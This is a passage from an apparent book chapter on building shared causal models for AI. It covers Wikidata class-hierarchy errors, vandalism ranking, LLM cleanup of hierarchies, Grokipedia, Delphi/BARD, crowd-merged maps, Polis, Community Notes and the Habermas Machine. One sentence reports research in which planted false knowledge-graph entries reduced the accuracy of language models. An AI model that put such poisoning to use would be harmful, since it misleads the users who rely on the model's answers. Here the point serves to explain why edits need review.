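In *Who Models the World*, Piscopo and Simperl (2018) studied 190,765 registered people who edited Wikidata between March 2013 and September 2017. For each month, they grouped the active users by how much they edited, what they edited and how often they joined discussions. Two groups fit the data best. "Leaders" edited far more, discussed more, and spent more effort on properties and class links. Everyone else was a "contributor". Only 8,112 people, or about 4%, were leaders in any month.

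Piscopo and Simperl expected leaders to tidy up the hierarchy, so the number of classes would fall or grow more slowly when leaders were more active. They found no such effect, but the hierarchy did get deeper, and classes had more subclasses on average. It is hard to say whether this was an improvement. Some researchers consider deep hierarchies more reliable, others find them harder to use, and the study didn't measure whether the links were correct.

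Few people shape the structure of a model that anyone may edit. Some of this concentration is probably useful, because experienced editors said in an earlier study that newcomers often choose the wrong property for class links. But nobody appoints the leaders or checks that they know about chemistry or genetics.

A single bot can greatly change Wikidata's class structure. In March 2016, one bot added about 400,000 classes by entering individual proteins and genes as subclasses, equivalent to more than a quarter of all the classes Wikidata had eighteen months later. The entries were not formally wrong, but Piscopo and Simperl think it very unlikely that anyone will ever add instances to them.

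### Errors in the hierarchy, and attempts to repair them

Editors most often confuse "instance of" with "subclass of". *A Study of the Quality of Wikidata* (2021) found nearly half a million cases in which an editor had replaced one with the other. For example, an editor changed "laboratory centrifuge" from an instance of laboratory equipment to a subclass of it. Most of these changes seem to have been corrections, so the figure is evidence both that the mistake is common and that the community fixes it.

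Zhao and Takeda (2025), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy*, drew five random samples of 100 entities from each of six subject areas and flagged any entity that was both an instance of one meaningful class and a subclass of another. In most areas they flagged at least 40% of the entities, and in some, such as genetics and geography, between 80% and nearly 100%. Zhao and Takeda accept that some things have more than one aspect and that calling them all errors would be unjustified, so these percentages are not error rates.

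Patel-Schneider and Doğan looked for contradictions in Wikidata. A class whose members are individuals, such as "human", is first-order. A class whose members are first-order classes, such as "watercraft type", is second-order, and so on. A class that has members can have only one order, but in June 2024, 3,159 of Wikidata's 3,238 third-order classes were also second-order. Wikidata also listed several people as instances of themselves, and "Bennifer", the nickname of a celebrity couple, as an instance of Jennifer Lopez.

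They then made repairs by hand and repeated the searches in August. They broke 113 loops in which an item was wrongly an instance of itself, corrected some of the most general classes, and fixed dozens of items wrongly listed as instances of particular people.

| | Before repairs | After repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Third-order classes | 3,238 | 3,565 |
| Third-order classes that are also second-order | 3,159 | 3,446 |
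| Classes that would have to be of at least sixth order | 1,413 | 722 |

Hardly any class should be above the third order, so the drop in the last row is a real improvement, and it came from a small number of edits. The contradictions about third-order classes remained almost as common as before. Removing one source of conflict for the chemical classes had exposed another, because "protein family" was second-order by one route and third-order by a different one. (Other people also edited Wikidata between the two searches, so the repairs may not account for every change.)

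Disjoint classes show even more clearly how errors spread. Doğan and Patel-Schneider counted about 10 million cases in which a class or an item belonged to two classes that editors had declared disjoint. They traced these to 14,480 "culprits", the most general classes that fell under both. Of these, 10,656 were below "gene", an item that editors had used both for a sequence of bases, which is information, and for a physical molecule. Removing the links that made "gene" an abstract entity would fix all 10,656, almost three-quarters of the total.

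Editors can see from a contradiction that something is wrong, but not which link to change. Doğan and Patel-Schneider concluded that genes are physical, but they classified "biological sequence", where a similar ambiguity caused about 50,000 violations among subclasses, as data. They based the second decision on a curated ontology (a formal hierarchy of classes) from the biomedical repository BioPortal. Sometimes the constraint itself is wrong. For example, one constraint divided vehicles into land vehicles, watercraft, aircraft and spacecraft, which left no place for seaplanes.

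These errors mostly have innocent causes. For example, "food waste" can mean food that was thrown away or the act of wasting it, and the two meanings belong under different parent classes. Editors usually get no warning when they create a contradiction, and they need a special plug-in to see warnings about disjoint classes. Patel-Schneider and Doğan attribute the missing warnings partly to a lack of tools and partly to hostility within the community towards anything that makes editing harder. They would at least like editors to get a warning when they create a loop.

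### Editors who act on requests

The Gene Ontology is a shared description of what genes do, with more than 40,000 classes. It relies instead on expert editors to make changes. Biologists who want a new class, or think a link is wrong, file a request on a public website. The editors discuss it and make the change if they agree. Software then checks the result for contradictions before the next release.

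The Gene Ontology's review process would probably have caught the problem with "gene" before it reached ten thousand classes, but it is slower. A Wikidata editor can change a link in under a minute, whereas a request to the Gene Ontology has to wait for an editor with the right knowledge, and the project needs grants to pay for that work. Wikidata could not review its 4.2 million classes this way. At ten minutes per class, one full-time editor would need about 400 years to review them all once.

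Comparing the two projects' error rates would be misleading. The Gene Ontology's software keeps known kinds of contradiction out of its releases, while Wikidata publishes them, so Wikidata will look worse on any count of contradictions. Such a count leaves out links that are consistent but false. The Gene Ontology also covers a single science, whose practitioners largely agree about what counts as evidence. Editors of a famine model would include economists, agronomists and people who have lived through famines, and they may not agree about that.

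A group can use different processes for different parts of the model. Wikidata already uses a slow process for properties and a fast one for everything else. The disjointness results suggest that this division is wrong, because the links above "gene" matter more than most new properties. It would make more sense to review changes to the few hundred most general classes in advance and leave the lower levels open.

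### Catching bad edits after they are made

In 2017, iPhone users who asked for Bulgaria's national anthem were told it was "Despacito", a pop song, because somebody had vandalised Bulgaria's entry in Wikidata. Researchers have planted false entries in knowledge graphs and found that even a few can noticeably reduce the accuracy of language models that use those graphs to answer questions.

Wikidata receives around ten edits per second, too many for volunteers to check each one, so software ranks them by how suspicious they look. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2025) presents a new ranking system. It turns every change, including changes to links, into text, and a language model estimates how likely the edit is to be vandalism. A second program combines this estimate with facts about the edit and the editor, such as the age of the account. The researchers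 tested the system on three months of edits people made by hand.

| Share of vandalism that reviewers want to catch | Share of edits they must review |
|---|---|
| 70% | 4% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 29% |

With the system Wikidata used at the time, catching 99% would have required reviewing 55% of edits. The improvement is large, but going from 90% to 99% still more than triples the review work.

We may also learn little from these results about disputed structure. Trokhymovych and colleagues treated an edit as vandalism if another editor had reversed it, so a false link that nobody noticed counted as a good edit. They also left out edits from "edit wars", in which people repeatedly undo each other's changes. That made sense for a study of vandalism, but disputes over whether conflict causes famine or the reverse would look much like edit wars. The new system also did better than the old one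 on a further sample that an experienced editor labelled by hand, so the reliance on reversals doesn't explain its advantage.

Newcomers bear much of the burden of false alarms. The old system flagged edits from anonymous users at 5.7 times the rate for registered users, and the new one at 4.4 times. Some difference is expected because anonymous edits are more often vandalism. A version that ignored who the editor was reduced the ratio to about 2, but it was less accurate overall. Earlier research found that newcomers whose edits are reversed are more likely to leave, so a system that catches slightly more vandalism may also drive away some future editors.

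Administrators can protect an item that many pages use, so that only confirmed accounts may edit it. An account becomes confirmed automatically after four days and 50 edits, according to *Talking Wikidata* (2024). This stops casual vandals, but it would also stop an agronomist who registered to correct one mistake. It would not stop a company with a commercial interest in the famine model, which could easily wait four days.

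When these checks fail, editors can undo the damage, because Wikidata keeps every earlier version of every page. This is probably the main reason such an open project works. But undoing an edit doesn't correct the answers that AI systems gave in the meantime. Piscopo and Simperl point out that a program could get very different results from Wikidata at different times as editors change its class links. An AI that gives important advice should therefore record which version of the model it used, so that people can find the advice that relied on a bad link.

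### Bots and language models as editors

Bots make most of Wikidata's edits. The community approves each bot for particular tasks, and the bot's operator is responsible for any damage. This works well for routine jobs such as copying identifiers from another database. But the 400,000 protein and gene classes show that a bot can follow its instructions perfectly and still commit a community to a questionable structure before any real discussion.

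Language models can also judge structure. Peng and colleagues had three models from different developers vote on the links in Wikidata's class hierarchy. For a link that makes A a subclass of B, they asked each model whether A is a kind of B and, separately, whether B is a kind of A.

| Is A a kind of B? | Is B a kind of A? | What happens to the link |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | It stays |
| Yes | Yes | A and B merge |
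| No | Yes | The program cuts it, or merges A and B if cutting would disconnect part of the hierarchy |
| No | No | The program cuts it, unless this would disconnect more than three classes |

Asking in both directions is a good check that could also be used to build a causal model, because a language model that agrees with everything will contradict itself. In this hierarchy, the check removed the link that classified films as conditions. Together with other rules, such as removing most classes that have no Wikipedia page, it reduced 4.2 million classes to 35,000. The researchers then discarded the 7% of facts that didn't fit the new hierarchy or its simplified constraints.

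The result contains no type violations only because the program deleted whatever would have caused one, presumably including some true facts. Under the exception in the table's last row, the program also keeps a link it has classified as wrong if a large branch depends on it, and those are the links that matter most. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that checking one link at a time misses errors that build up along a chain. For example, it may be reasonable to classify a book as a communications medium, but a series of further reasonable links classified it as a kind of state.

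On tasks such as classifying things and judging how similar two documents are, the cleaned version did about as well as the original or better on most measures, though clearly worse on some measures of clustering. The cleaning had removed more than 99% of the classes, so these results suggest that most of them had contributed little. But forecasting famine requires a program to follow long chains of links, which these tasks probably don't, so a wrong link in a causal model would do more harm.

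Peng and colleagues changed a copy, which Wikidata's editors remain free to ignore. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikidata and Wikipedia, takes a similar view of AI in general. Its April 2025 strategy is to use AI for tedious tasks, such as spotting vandalism and finding information, so that human editors have more time for discussion and judgment.

Grokipedia, by contrast, is an online encyclopaedia written by a language model. Elon Musk's company xAI launched it in October 2025, and the company's model, Grok, writes the articles and accepts or rejects the edits readers suggest. Soon after the launch, Harold Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech compared it with Wikipedia. They found that many articles closely followed Wikipedia's text, and that Grokipedia was much more likely than Wikipedia to cite sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable. The study covered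 the first articles, not Grok's decisions on suggested edits, and the underlying models have improved a great deal since then.

When the same AI writes an article and judges corrections to it, it is likely to make the same mistakes in both roles. This is the main weakness of the arrangement, and better models would not remove it. Peng and colleagues used models from three developers partly for this reason. A company that controls the only judge can also retrain it to change which corrections it accepts across every article at once. Capturing the system this way is simpler than capturing Wikidata, where a faction would have to win thousands of separate disputes in public.

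### Causal links, which seldom have a source each

Wikidata also has properties for causes. *Help:Modeling causes* describes "has cause" for whatever ultimately produced an effect, "has immediate cause" for the last step, and "has contributing factor" for something that influenced the effect without causing it. The scheme comes from American death certificates. To tell a cause from a contributing factor, the editor asks whether removing the factor would have prevented the effect.

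This works best for single events that somebody has investigated. The official report on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 has separate chapters on causes and contributing causes, so an editor can cite it. Even there, sources disagree about whether communication failure was a cause or a contributing cause. Under the guidance, editors should record such disagreements using Wikidata's system for ranking conflicting claims, and should not mark a controversial cause as preferred.

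The test is a poor fit for the famine model. In the earlier figures, yields are poor in 20% of peaceful seasons, so peace doesn't reliably prevent a bad harvest. Conflict would count only as a contributing factor, along with anything else that has a significant influence. If a drought and a war would each have destroyed the same harvest alone, neither counts as a cause under the test, because removing one would still leave the other to destroy it. Even the guidance describes a graph with weighted links as a more robust way to represent causes.

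Such a graph is also harder to source. A claim about one explosion can cite a commission's report, but few publications state that conflict directly reduces yields in a particular region once rainfall is taken into account. That claim usually rests on several surveys, some local knowledge and an argument about how farming works. A strict citation rule would exclude true links and encourage editors to cite papers that only report a correlation.

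Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* that simple statements of the kind Wikidata uses can't express enough. For example, a drug may increase or reduce a gene's activity depending on the context. They want a future resource to store each piece of knowledge with its provenance and to emphasise the context in which it applies. For a causal link, this could be a short written case giving the records or surveys behind the link, the supposed mechanism, the places and years it covers, and a finding that would count against it. Other editors could then dispute the case even if nobody had published it.

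Missing links also need a written justification. Wikidata is incomplete by design, so the absence of a statement that conflict causes famine doesn't imply that the statement is false. In a causal graph, however, leaving out the link from conflict to famine means that conflict does not directly cause famine. An editor who deletes a link should therefore have to justify the deletion as fully as an editor who adds one justifies the addition. The justification should stay attached to the pair of variables, where anyone who wants to restore the link will find it.

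Automatic checks carry over well because they don't depend on sources. They can also be stricter in a causal graph than in Wikidata. A few very general Wikidata classes, such as "entity", are instances of themselves, but a loop in a causal graph always breaks the calculation, so the software can refuse every loop. It can also refuse any arrow from a later variable to an earlier one. However, it can't decide which link in a loop is wrong. If it rejects the latest edit, it favors whoever added their link first. It would be fairer to show reviewers all the links in the loop, with the case for each, and let them choose.

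Keeping old versions is just as useful for a causal model, but undoing a change is harder. Suppose one editor deletes the link from conflict to yields, and another later adds a link from yields to conflict. Restoring the first link would then create a loop. The software also has to save the old probability table for yields, because deleting the link changes it.

Vandalism detection carries over less well. It could still catch nonsense, such as a link from pop songs to famine. But it is trained on edits that people reversed, and a pesticide company's link from locusts to famine would look like any other reasonable contribution, so someone who understands locusts would have to notice it.

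Wikidata's practice of discussing a new property before creating it is probably the most useful one to borrow, provided that a group applies it to the edits with the widest effects. In a causal model, software can estimate those effects in advance by calculating which forecasts and recommendations would change. An editor could then correct a survey figure for one district immediately if no recommendation changed, but would have to persuade other people before reversing the arrow between conflict and yields, because that would also reverse the agency's plan.

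## Building a causal model by group discussion

People can build a causal model by discussing it, much as Wikidata's editors discuss a new property before creating it. Discussion lets a group use facts that only one member knew, and lets members point out flaws in each other's arguments. But it can also lead everyone to adopt the most senior person's mistake. So it isn't obvious that people will draw a better graph by talking than by working alone and having somebody merge the results.

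### Drawing one diagram in a workshop

*Group model building* comes from system dynamics, a field that simulates how quantities such as grain stocks change through feedback. A facilitator leads a group through one or more workshops. For the famine model, the steps would typically be:

1. The group agrees on the problem and sketches how it has changed over time, for example as a curve of how many people went hungry each year.
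2. Members list variables that might explain the curve, and the facilitator merges duplicates.
3. They draw arrows between the variables and mark each one plus or minus. The arrow from conflict to yields gets a minus, because more conflict means smaller harvests.
4. They look for loops. If hunger leads to conflict and conflict reduces yields, hunger feeds itself.
5. In some projects, a modeller turns the diagram into equations, and the group checks whether a simulation reproduces the curve from step 1.

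Loops are welcome in these diagrams, so an AI can't use one as a Bayesian network until somebody gives the variables dates.

Scott, Cavana and Cameron (2016), in *Recent evidence on the effectiveness of group model building*, count at least 45 quantitative studies of the method since 1987. Few seem to address whether the diagrams were right. Scott and colleagues ask researchers to supplement surveys with more objective measures, which suggests that much of the evidence consists of participants' opinions. Even a controlled study, *Is Group Model Building worthwhile?*, measured members' perceptions when it compared 13 groups that used the method with 13 that didn't. Gerrits and Vaandrager (2017), in *Group Model Building in a Pressure Cooker*, say progress has been slow because facilitators adapt the method to each setting, which makes it hard to establish which parts work.

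In *Assessing the efficacy of group model building workshops in an applied setting*, Valcourt, Walters and colleagues (2020) used a more objective measure. They interviewed participants before several community workshops, turned the interviews into causal diagrams and compared these with the diagrams the groups drew. The workshops increased agreement about the relevant factors, the links between them and the feedback loops.

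That measures agreement, so a workshop in which everyone adopted the same false link would have scored just as well. *Explaining how group model building supports enduring agreement* (Scott, 2017) treats lasting agreement as the method's main benefit. A committee that has to carry out a plan together needs that agreement, but an AI that recommends interventions needs the causal links to be correct.

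### Private drafts before discussion

The Delphi method is meant to provide the benefits of discussion without the pressure to conform. Participants don't meet or learn one another's names. Each answers alone, a facilitator reports the answers back to everyone (often with reasons), and each person answers again. Most changes of mind happen in the second round. A 1999 review found that, for short-term forecasts and estimates of quantities, Delphi generally did better than both free discussion and an average of the first answers. This is some evidence that the same people do better after a structured exchange than they do alone, but the result may not carry over to causal graphs, which are much more complicated than a single number.

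Nicholson, Korb and colleagues (2020), in *BARD*, adapted Delphi to Bayesian networks. Their software takes a group of analysts through six steps: exploring the problem, choosing variables, drawing arrows, entering probabilities, testing the network on particular scenarios and writing a report. At each step:

1. Each analyst works alone, and can't see anyone else's version.
2. The analyst publishes a draft under a pseudonym. Only then do the other published drafts and the discussion of that step become visible.
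3. Analysts compare drafts, argue about them and copy parts they like.
4. A facilitator combines the drafts into a group version, or adopts one analyst's draft whole. The facilitator should not add new ideas, but makes the final decision when people disagree.
5. Analysts comment on the group version and can revise their own work, including work from earlier steps.

BARD's process is looser than classic Delphi, in which everyone waits for the end of a round and sees only the facilitator's summary. Running several rounds for each of six steps took far too long, so BARD lets analysts see one another's drafts directly and move on when they like. Nicholson and colleagues accept that this may bring back some of the biases Delphi was meant to remove. Analysts who publish late can still draw their first drafts independently, but those who published early have had longer to persuade the others.

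In *Individuals vs. BARD*, Korb, Nyberg and colleagues (2020) tested the whole BARD system. They randomly assigned 198 people to 25 BARD teams of six to nine, and 58 to work alone with Google's office software and some training in calculating probabilities by hand. Over five weeks, everyone worked on three puzzles about evidence, two of them in two parts. Markers then scored the written reports.

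| Problem | BARD teams, average points | Individuals, average points | Points available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking and cancer | 7.4 | 3.5 | 13 |
| Kernel error, part 1 | 8.4 | 4.1 | 18 |
| Kernel error, part 2 | 9.8 | 2.8 | 16 |
| Cyberattack, part 1 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 22 |
| Cyberattack, part 2 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 16 |

On the three problems, the teams outscored the individuals by 1.4 to 2.2 times the standard deviation of the individuals' scores, which is a very large difference. About half the participants dropped out, but the dropout rates were similar in both groups.

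The teams had both company and better tools, so it's hard to tell how much each helped. *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving* (Cruz, Desai and colleagues, 2020) helps to separate the two, because its 29 BARD users worked alone. They earned 48% of the available points, against 32% for 30 people without BARD. In the team experiment, teams using BARD earned 41% and the comparison group earned 17%. Korb and colleagues take the wider gap as a sign that teamwork added something. But lone users of BARD did better than teams using it, and the gap widened mainly because the comparison group did so badly. The lone users also worked in a laboratory, for bonuses, and one of their three problems was different, so we can't tell from the two experiments whether teamwork helped or hurt. Neither experiment included groups who talked without BARD, so the effect of talking is unmeasured. Korb and colleagues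 think it highly unlikely that such groups would have beaten the BARD teams on these puzzles, which is plausible.

Korb and colleagues also summarise an earlier experiment that looked at structure alone. People who had used BARD before chose variables from a list and drew arrows between them. The researchers then showed them graphs selected from earlier participants' work but presented as their teammates'. The participants rated these graphs and revised their own. The researchers scored each graph by the number of changes needed to make it correct. Both the revised graphs and the top-rated ones were better than the first drafts, by 0.5 to 1.3 standard deviations.

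This is the most direct evidence that people draw better structures after seeing other people's. Some of the improvement may have come from having a second try, and some from the researchers' selection. The puzzles also had correct answers that a careful reader could work out from the text, and one person who solves such a puzzle can usually convince the rest. If an agency's staff disagree about whether war ruins harvests or bad harvests start wars, the person who is right may be unable to prove it.

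### Merging maps that people drew alone

Aminpour, Gray and colleagues (2020), in *Wisdom of Stakeholder Crowds in Complex Social-ecological Systems*, built a causal model without group discussion. They asked 218 people in north-western Germany (135 anglers, 52 managers of angling clubs and 31 fisheries managers) what affects the number of pike in a lake. Each person drew a map of causes and effects from a list of concepts such as spawning grounds, cormorants and angling pressure, and gave every arrow a strength between −1 and +1. The researchers merged these maps and compared the result with one they had made in the same way from the maps of 17 fisheries scientists.

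*Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of Stakeholders to Understand Social-Ecological Systems* (Aminpour Mohammadabadi, 2020), a dissertation that reprints the study, reports that the merged map of the whole crowd matched about 70% of the scientists' pattern of strong links. Maps merged from a single type of participant matched between 53% and 63%, and random maps matched about 30%.

The method of merging greatly affected how closely the crowd's map resembled the scientists'. The next table gives an overall score for this resemblance in links and predictions, where 1 is the best possible.

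| Method of merging | Score |
|---|---|
| Average all 218 maps | 0.36 |
| Average within each type of participant, then average the three results | 0.56 |
| Average within each type of participant, then take the median of the three results | 0.65 |

With a plain average, adding people improved the map at first and then made it worse. The dissertation attributes this to things everyone notices, such as reeds and bait fish, crowding out specialised knowledge. The make-up of the crowd probably mattered too, because anglers were 62% of the participants and so had 62% of the weight in a plain average, compared with a third when each type of participant counted equally. When the researchers merged by type first, larger crowds always did better.

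The median keeps one group's peculiar error out of the map, but it also discards whatever only one group knows, and the scores don't show this loss. Suppose agronomists give the link from locusts to famine an average strength of 0.9, while traders and aid workers, who have never seen a swarm, leave it out. The median of 0.9, 0 and 0 is 0, so the link disappears. For a shared model, it would be better to flag such links and ask the group that included them to explain them.

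A second study, which appeared in a journal in 2021, covered striped bass off Massachusetts. According to the dissertation's version, 13 recreational fishers, 11 commercial fishers and 8 managers drew maps online. Eight scientists then rated the merged maps without knowing whose they were. On structure, the combined map scored 65%, the managers' 55%, the recreational fishers' 48% and the commercial fishers' 43%. These are ratings on a seven-point scale converted to percentages, so they don't mean that 65% of the links were right. The combined map also drew on 32 people and the others on 13 at most, so its advantage could partly reflect numbers. (The pike study counts against that explanation, since simply adding people to a plain average eventually made the map worse.)

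The dissertation also treats loops and indirect effects as signs of a good map, because the combined map had more of them than a random graph would. But having many loops doesn't show that any of them are correct.

Both studies measure accuracy by agreement with scientists, so they can't detect mistakes that scientists and fishers share. German anglers must pass a course that covers aquatic ecology, which would bring their maps closer to the scientists' even without merging. The researchers also supplied most of the concepts. Maps from people who hadn't agreed on what to call things, or how finely to divide them, would have been much harder to combine.

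### Everyone editing at once

Causeworks, a program for American military planners, takes nearly the opposite approach to BARD. In *Causeworks Collaboration*, Kapler, Gray and colleagues describe a shared digital whiteboard on which a team builds a causal model. When anyone adds, changes or deletes a factor or link, everyone else sees it immediately. Analyses are private, and one planner can test how sensitive the model is to a factor while another redraws the arrows leading to it. The test result may then be out of date within minutes. Projections update automatically, but the software doesn't notify individual users that a result is out of date. Users could avoid this by making their own copy of the model, but they said they generally preferred a current model to a stable one.

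In exercises with teams of five to ten, the planners divided the model by topic, such as politics and the economy, or by country, then joined the parts and drew the links between them. This is an efficient way to build a large model, and specialists draw the parts they know. But if only one planner works on the economy, nobody else has an independent opinion to check it against. Causeworks also suggests factors and links from documents, so a mistake in a widely reported news story could enter several parts of the model.

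Kapler and colleagues had not yet formally tested the effect on the quality of the models. An AI should record which version of the model each answer came from, which is even more important here than in Wikidata because everyone edits at once.

### Adapting platforms for opinions

Causeworks suits a group of ten people but not one of ten thousand. Several online systems find points of agreement in much larger groups, but they were built for opinions and would each need changes to handle causal links.

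*Polis* collects short statements. Participants vote to agree, disagree or pass on each, and can add statements of their own but can't reply to anyone else's. The software places people who vote alike near one another and divides them into groups. It then looks for statements that every group supports. For each group, it takes the number who agreed plus one, divided by the number who voted plus two, and multiplies the results together. (The added numbers stop a few early votes from producing extreme scores.)

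Suppose 189 of 198 traders and 4 of 48 farmers agree with a statement. That is 78% of everyone, but the statement scores only 0.95 × 0.1, or about 0.1. If 119 of the traders and 29 of the farmers agree with another statement, it has 60% support overall but scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. In a 2015 consultation on Uber in Taiwan, this approach helped the company's supporters and opponents find several rules for Uber that they agreed on.

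Polis would reward vague statements such as "war and hunger go together", which would win support from every group because it leaves open which causes which. An organiser would have to replace free statements with a fixed question for each pair of variables: does A directly affect B, does B directly affect A, or neither? The question would also have to specify what stays the same, because someone who thinks conflict causes famine only through the harvest would agree that "conflict causes famine" but not that "conflict causes famine even if the harvest is good". The software would still need to check for loops, since links that each win a majority can together form one. Polis's method of grouping voters would still be useful without changes, because it would put people who draw the same chain of links together and let the agency see the competing theories before anyone averaged them.

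*Community Notes*, on the social network X, lets volunteers write short notes correcting posts and rate each other's notes. X shows a note to the public only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. The software doesn't ask about anyone's politics. It infers viewpoints from past ratings by fitting this model:

rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

The rating runs from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), and μ is the average over all notes and users. The term iᵤ measures how generously user u rates notes. The numbers fᵤ and fₙ place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints that the software calculates. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for the viewpoints of the people who rated it. In the basic version of the model that X published, a note needs an iₙ of at least 0.40.

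A faction can't get a note displayed just by being large. Suppose μ is 0.3 and all users are equally generous. Ninety users with a viewpoint of +1 rate a note helpful and ten with a viewpoint of −1 rate it unhelpful, so its average rating is 0.9. But the model can fit these ratings with fₙ = 0.5 and iₙ = 0.2, because 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0, so the note stays hidden. A note that both sides rate 0.8 on average has fₙ = 0 and iₙ = 0.5, so X displays it. The real software also penalises large values, which pulls these numbers towards zero.

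The notes have a mixed record. A 2024 study in the medical journal *JAMA* judged about 97% of 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be entirely accurate. The filter may not be the reason, since the people who wrote the notes may have been careful anyway. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found that more than 90% of the roughly 1.7 million notes written up to March 2025 never reached the public. On divisive subjects, a true note may fail to pass the filter because one side dislikes it.

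To use this model for causal links, the agency would have to ask raters whether a link is correct rather than helpful, and show them the evidence. The model also scores each note separately, but whether a link is correct depends on the rest of the graph. A direct link from conflict to famine may be correct until somebody adds "blocked roads" as a step between them, so the agency would have to reopen the ratings of nearby links after every such edit. The AI would also interpret a hidden link as "no direct effect", so the agency couldn't leave nine links in ten undecided and hidden. It would need a third status, "disputed", that the AI takes into account.

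Google DeepMind's *Habermas Machine*, which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues described in *Science* in 2024, writes statements for a small group to endorse. Each member gives an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule picks a winner, the members criticise it, and the system revises it. In tests with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

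A mediator can write a statement that a group agrees on but that is too vague to serve as a causal model. People who disagree about whether conflict lowers crop yields or low yields cause conflict might all endorse "conflict and poor harvests reinforce each other", which the AI couldn't calculate with. The system would have to draft graphs instead, show what each one predicts about a peace deal or an irrigation scheme, and attach every criticism to a particular link. Its second model, trained to predict which drafts people will like, would still be a problem, because people may like a graph that flatters them.

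The *moral graph*, from the Meaning Alignment Institute, is the only one of these systems that already produces a graph. A chatbot interviews people about how an AI should respond in a difficult situation and helps them state the value behind their answer. Participants then read stories about someone who moved from one value to another, and vote on whether that person became wiser. If enough agree, the graph gets an arrow from the old value to the wiser one. In a trial with 500 Americans, 89% said the process represented them well.

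The design could be adapted by replacing each story with a short case for a causal link and asking participants what would happen if somebody intervened on the cause. If nearly everyone who considers two values thinks one is wiser, that may be enough to justify an arrow between them, but whether a causal link exists doesn't depend on how people vote. Even if nearly everyone thinks that conflict causes poor harvests, peace may not improve them.

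### When agreement is evidence of accuracy

All these systems reward agreement between people who differ, on the assumption that different people make different mistakes. Suppose the agency accepts a link only if economists, agronomists and local farmers all support it, and each group has a 0.2 probability of supporting a given false link. If their mistakes are independent, the false link is accepted with probability 0.2³, or less than 1%. If there is also a 10% chance that a shared source, such as a widely read report, misleads all three groups, the false link is accepted about 11% of the time, almost always because of the shared source.

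The same rule also rejects many true links. If each group independently recognises a given true link with probability 0.7, all three do so only 34% of the time. So agreement across groups is decent evidence for a link if the groups learned about it in different ways, but a lack of agreement is weak evidence against it.

The effect of shared mistakes on a crowd's average can be calculated. If n people make errors of equal size, and any two people's errors have correlation ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

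n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent people. With ρ = 0.3, a hundred people are worth about 3.3 independent ones, and so are a million. Recruiting a few people with different training or from another region would do more good than recruiting thousands more of the same kind. An error that everybody makes in the same direction is worse still, because no amount of averaging reduces it.

Discussion changes these correlations. Suppose three advisers estimate how much conflict raises the probability of poor yields, and the true figure is 0.4. Their private estimates are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8, which average exactly 0.4. The third adviser is the most senior, and after a meeting the other two move halfway towards her estimate, to 0.45 and 0.55. The advisers now agree more, and their individual estimates are more accurate on the whole, with the mean squared error falling from 0.087 to 0.062. But the group's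 average has moved from the correct figure to 0.6.

Experiments on sharing estimates within a group have found both good and bad effects. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues showed that when students could see one another's estimates of facts, the estimates converged without the group becoming more accurate. In 2017 Joshua Becker and colleagues found that groups became more accurate when everyone had equal influence, apparently because people who were already accurate changed their answers less. When one person was at the centre, the group moved towards that person's estimate, whether or not it was right. A BARD facilitator or the commander of a planning team is in that central position.

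In the most encouraging experiment, Joaquin Navajas and colleagues asked more than 5,000 people in an auditorium to estimate quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People answered alone, then agreed on answers in groups of five. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of all the individual answers. People talked within their groups but not between them, so the groups' mistakes remained fairly independent. The result matches the pike study, in which averaging within groups before combining them also worked best, though estimating a tower's height is much easier than drawing a causal graph.

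Computer simulations support this, with some exceptions. In *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network*, Gomez and Lazer (2019) found that groups did best in the long run when people with similar knowledge worked near one another, because this preserved the variety of knowledge across the whole population. A review, *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, also finds that groups benefit from starting with varied solutions and not reaching consensus too soon. But in the simulations of *Network structure shapes the impact of diversity in collective learning*, differences in skill slowed groups down on simple tasks and had no consistent effect on complex ones. Agents in many such simulations can also tell when a neighbour has found a better solution, whereas an economist usually can't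 tell whether an agronomist's arrow improves the causal model.

Group discussion can also fail to bring out what only one person knows. Garold Stasser and William Titus showed in 1985 that groups tend to discuss facts that all their members already have, and so miss a better choice they could have found by pooling what each knew. Private drafts help because a facilitator can see which links appear in only one draft and open the meeting with those.

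For the famine model, the agency should probably have small groups with different backgrounds draw separate graphs, with each person first making a private draft. It should compare the groups' graphs before they meet and spend the meeting on the links they treat differently. Each person should then revise in private. The agency should keep the first drafts because they are the only record of what people thought independently. If ten people support a link at the end but only one drew it at the start, the other nine have judged that person's evidence but added none of their own.

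### Agreeing on a diagram without understanding it

People can also agree on a graph without knowing what it implies. Suppose everyone at a workshop approves a graph in which conflict affects crop yields and crop yields affect famine. A doctor in the group assumes that the graph accounts for roadblocks that stop food convoys, because it includes conflict and everybody knows that wars block roads. But the graph has no direct link from conflict to famine, so the AI will assume that conflict affects famine only through crop yields.

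The facilitator could test whether participants understand the diagram by asking each of them separately what the model would predict in a case the group hadn't discussed. A show of hands or a survey about whether the workshop was useful won't reveal this. The question might be whether famine is any more likely than in peacetime if the harvest is good but the fighting continues. Someone who understands the diagram will answer that, according to the model, it isn't. They may add that the model is wrong, which would be more useful to the agency than their approval. If half the group answers yes, those people have approved a diagram that contradicts what they believe.

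BARD's fifth step comes close to such a test, because analysts can set variables in one another's networks and see what changes. It would work better if they had to write down a prediction before the software showed the result. If the two differ, either the analyst has misread the graph or the graph is missing something the analyst knows. The group has to find out which before it lets an AI rely on the link.

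## Keeping rival structures side by side

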